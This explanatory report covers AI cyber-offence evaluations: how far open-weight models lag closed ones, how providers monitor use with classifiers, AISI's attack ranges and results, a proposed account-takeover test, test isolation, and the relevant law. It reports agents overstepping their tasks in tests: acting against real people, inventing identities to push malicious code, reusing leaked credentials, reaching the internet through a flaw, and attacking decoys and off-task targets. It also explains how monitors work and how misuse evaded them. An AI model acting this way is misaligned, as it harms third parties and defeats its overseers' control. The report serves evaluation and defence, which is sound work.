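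On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from a longer simulated attack, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models even when new. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks.

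Another AISI measurement helps to show what such a gap means. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute put the doubling time for the length of security task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time at 4.7 months, as of February. At that rate, a model that is L months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L ÷ 4.7),

which is 1.8 for four months and 2.8 for seven. If the best closed model could complete a task that takes an expert ten hours, the open-weight model could manage one of about three and a half to five and a half hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved faster than this trend, so the difference in ability may have grown even if the delay in months has not.

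Publishing a model's weights also means that the developer can no longer monitor use, ban a customer or withdraw the model, as AISI points out. Criminals already take advantage of this, as the ARTEX attackers did with DeepSeek's models. Price also matters, because an attacker can run a cheaper model more times for the same money. A full-length run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore afford about 70 runs of the weaker model for each run of the stronger one, though the extra runs help only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds.

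Defenders of restricted access reply that even a few months gives people time to fix their software, which AISI calls preparation time. How much this helps depends on how quickly developers fix flaws, and the record so far is discouraging. Anthropic knew of 629 patches by early November. Even if all of them fixed flaws it had reported by May, open-source developers patched only 39 per cent of those flaws in about half a year, roughly how long open-weight models take to catch up.

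A company that runs its own login service can act much faster. After AISI's most recent tests, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The preparation time is therefore much more useful to well-staffed companies than to small projects. It is also limited. If the same lag applied to Astra, open-weight models with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027, although AISI warns that past gaps may not predict future ones.

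### What a provider can see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see each customer's prompts, the model's answers, the actions an agent requests and the account's history. It can't see what a customer does with an answer after copying it, or anything done with a downloaded model running on someone else's computer.

Nobody could read all these conversations, so providers use classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse. If the score passes a threshold, the provider can block the answer or refer the account to a reviewer. OpenAI also uses classifiers that examine the numbers a model computes internally, which can reveal things that the model's wording doesn't. Staff later search the records for misuse and close the accounts involved.

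For Astra, OpenAI extended this monitoring across separate conversations. In Okta's OpenClaw test, the attacker reset the agent partway through the theft. A monitor that covered the activity before and after the reset would have had a better chance of detecting the theft.

A second set of classifiers checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its task, and can stop it automatically. A person using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may then be able to review the action, but a task started by another company's program just stops. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

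Recent cases suggest that misuse can continue for weeks. The forum members used Mythos Preview for at least two weeks. They reportedly avoided security work, so a classifier looking for attacks would have had little to find, but an unfamiliar device or an odd login time might have exposed them. In the campaign that Amazon observed through its decoys, agents paid for model requests with stolen keys, and the campaign lasted 33 days before Amazon disrupted it. Requests made with a stolen key look to the provider as if they come from a paying customer, and spreading the work over many keys makes each account look less suspicious. Closing those accounts would also cut off the customers whose keys were stolen.

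Providers also need to share what they find, because the company that discovers an attack may not run the model the attackers used. Google, for example, did not think the criminals behind May's two-factor zero-day had used its own model.

### The cost to honest users

Monitoring also interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow, pause or stop some honest tasks, including defensive security work and tasks that have nothing to do with security. Agents that run for a long time are especially exposed. If a monitor wrongly stops one harmless step in 10,000, the probability that it interrupts a task of 2,000 steps is

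1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ = 18 per cent.

An engineer who leaves an agent repairing login software overnight would lose the night's work to an interruption almost one time in five. Vetted access reduces this problem for large companies, but a small firm without it has to accept the interruptions or use an open-weight model with no monitoring.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure. People discuss their health, families and work with assistants, and some paste live passwords and keys into their prompts. A provider that keeps these conversations to look for misuse creates another store of detailed personal data that thieves could target. It can limit the risk by scoring conversations with software, letting staff read only the flagged ones and deleting the rest quickly. However, it can't compare conversations over several weeks if it deletes them after a day. Keeping scores and short summaries for longer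 than the full text would be a reasonable compromise, though summaries can be revealing too.

### How AISI builds a test

A developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding how tightly to restrict it. Adversarial testing means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The same kind of test can measure how well a model attacks other systems. The tester must choose a target, the tools the model may use, the number and length of attempts, and a way to score them.

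AISI's best-known test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 computers in four connected sections. The attack has 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing credentials, moving from one computer to another and finally taking data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones and that the model works as an agent with a standard set of security tools. Each attempt ends after 100 million tokens.

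AISI scores both the average number of steps completed and the number of complete attacks. The average distinguishes between models that never complete the attack, and the number of complete attacks shows whether a model can finish without help. The table gives results for models that had ten attempts each, taken from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI's May update, and a joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and its US counterpart (CAISI, 2026). A dash means that AISI gave no average in its text.

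| Model | Weights | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | — | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | — | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3's results can support different estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind. It completed the attack about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, but on average it got only one step further than Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. The average is the steadier measure because it uses every attempt.

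Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and six in ten with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, so a score of zero does not prove that a model is harmless.

The token limit affects the score too. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, and a criminal might be willing to pay for more. AISI also notes that when a model stalls, the record doesn't show whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

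Other testers have reached similar conclusions about open-weight models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any challenge in one of the company's multi-step suites, but solved none in a harder suite.

### A network with no planted route

"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a real company network in important ways. AISI deliberately left a route through it, the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. Good results therefore show that a model can attack small, badly protected networks.

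AISI spent five months building a tougher network, Zero Energy, which had stronger protection, including automated security software on its computers, and no deliberately planted route. Each model began without a login and had to obtain the hash of an administrator's password. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

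GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In the cost model from earlier sections, an attack at that price could be profitable against a very small organisation.

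Several test conditions made success easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team responded to alarms. A Windows feature that protects login secrets was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models bypass computers they were meant to break into before reaching protected services. However, the NCSC observed that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities.

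### Testing account takeover directly

Neither network has real users, mailboxes full of personal messages, forgotten passwords or a help desk to deceive. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the results about breaking into company networks, but very little about whether rich personal data helps a model take over one person's email account.

A test could answer that question without endangering anyone. Researchers would build copies of an email service, an online shop and a help desk on an isolated network. They would then invent several hundred people, each with messages, photographs, contacts and old passwords, and give each person an account. The agent would attack similar groups of accounts under different conditions:

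| Condition | What the agent receives about each person |
|---|---|
| Baseline | An email address |
| Public information | The address and what a stranger could find online |
| Rich personal data | All of this, plus private messages, photographs and voice recordings |
| Old password | The address and one password from another site |

A takeover would count only if the agent could report a secret phrase that the researchers had placed in the mailbox. That prevents the agent from claiming a success it did not have. The main result would be

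added success = success rate with the data − success rate with only the address.

The researchers would need about 200 accounts in each group to reliably detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. They should repeat the test with guess limits, second factors and passkeys switched on, and count failed logins and alarms as well as takeovers. An attack that succeeds after 500 failed logins is less of a threat to a site that monitors failed logins.

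Testing with invented people has the same weakness as the test by Rehman and colleagues, since the agent may merely rediscover the rules that produced their passwords. Consenting volunteers can help by each opening an account on the copied email service and choosing a new password in their usual way, never one they use elsewhere. They could also contribute some of their own messages, after the researchers had removed the words and details of other people, who have not consented. The researchers would keep everything on the isolated network and delete it afterwards.

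Volunteers who know about the test will be more alert than ordinary people, so the test would probably underestimate how well deception works. Actors could play the help-desk staff by following real written procedures. The researchers should publish success rates and the defences that worked, but not the agent's successful messages or methods.

Such a test would cover attacks on a login or recovery process. Detecting memorised passwords requires the separate extraction tests described earlier, because a model could have memorised someone's password even if the agent using it failed to take over any account.

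### Keeping a test away from real systems

The tests that went wrong in 2026 show that isolation has to include cutting off internet access, which is the most important precaution. Carlini and colleagues did this when they searched for flaws.

In July, AISI gave agents an internet connection so that they could fetch their own tools, as a real attacker would. In ten of its 122 runs, an agent used it to act against real people or organisations. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, one agent invented online identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer rejected. Another agent left account credentials in public, and agents in later runs found and used them. Testers therefore also need to isolate runs from one another and give each run credentials that expire when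 it ends.

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a proposal for testing in stages. Testers would start with simulated networks and copies of real services, then move to monitored systems with approved targets and decoy data. They would allow outside access only in exceptional cases, with a fixed list of destinations and human approval for certain actions. This keeps much of the realism that AISI wanted. But the article also reports that OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages to the test. A network connected to even one such service is not fully sealed, so people still need to monitor it.

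Fictional targets need names that no real company has. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 both targeted real businesses whose names matched or nearly matched those of the fictional ones. Internet standards reserve address endings such as .test for this purpose, so nobody can register an address under them. The agent's instructions should also state which systems are off limits and give it a working way to stop.

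Live monitoring limits the damage when these precautions fail. The delay before the organisation responsible learned of a problem varied enormously.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the tester or developer learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Three days at most |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Nine days from the start |
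| Gemini in Irregular's exercise | May | Late July | Two to three months |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | After 30 July | Six months or more |

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI was not yet monitoring test runs in real time. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had added such monitoring, tightened internet access and changed how it designs tests. It had paused its riskiest tests in the meantime.

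OpenAI reports that stricter security for its own training and testing caused great cost and delay. Its new tests include decoys, which are tempting targets outside the task that an agent can attack without harming anyone. With public safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. Astra did attack targets outside its task in a later simulation by AISI, so a perfect score on one such test is little guarantee that a model will stay within its task elsewhere.

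Testers should also tell affected companies quickly, because a company that doesn't know about an intrusion can't change its passwords or warn its customers. AISI made its incident public within about a week, but the public didn't learn of the Gemini case for roughly four months.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must carry out adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to fine them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice calls for outside testers to have "appropriate" access to models but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

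A California law in force since 1 January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so a model taking over a few email accounts would probably not count.

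Older privacy law may apply sooner. Under the EU's data protection regulation, in force since May 2018, the company whose systems the agent entered must normally notify the authorities within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data.
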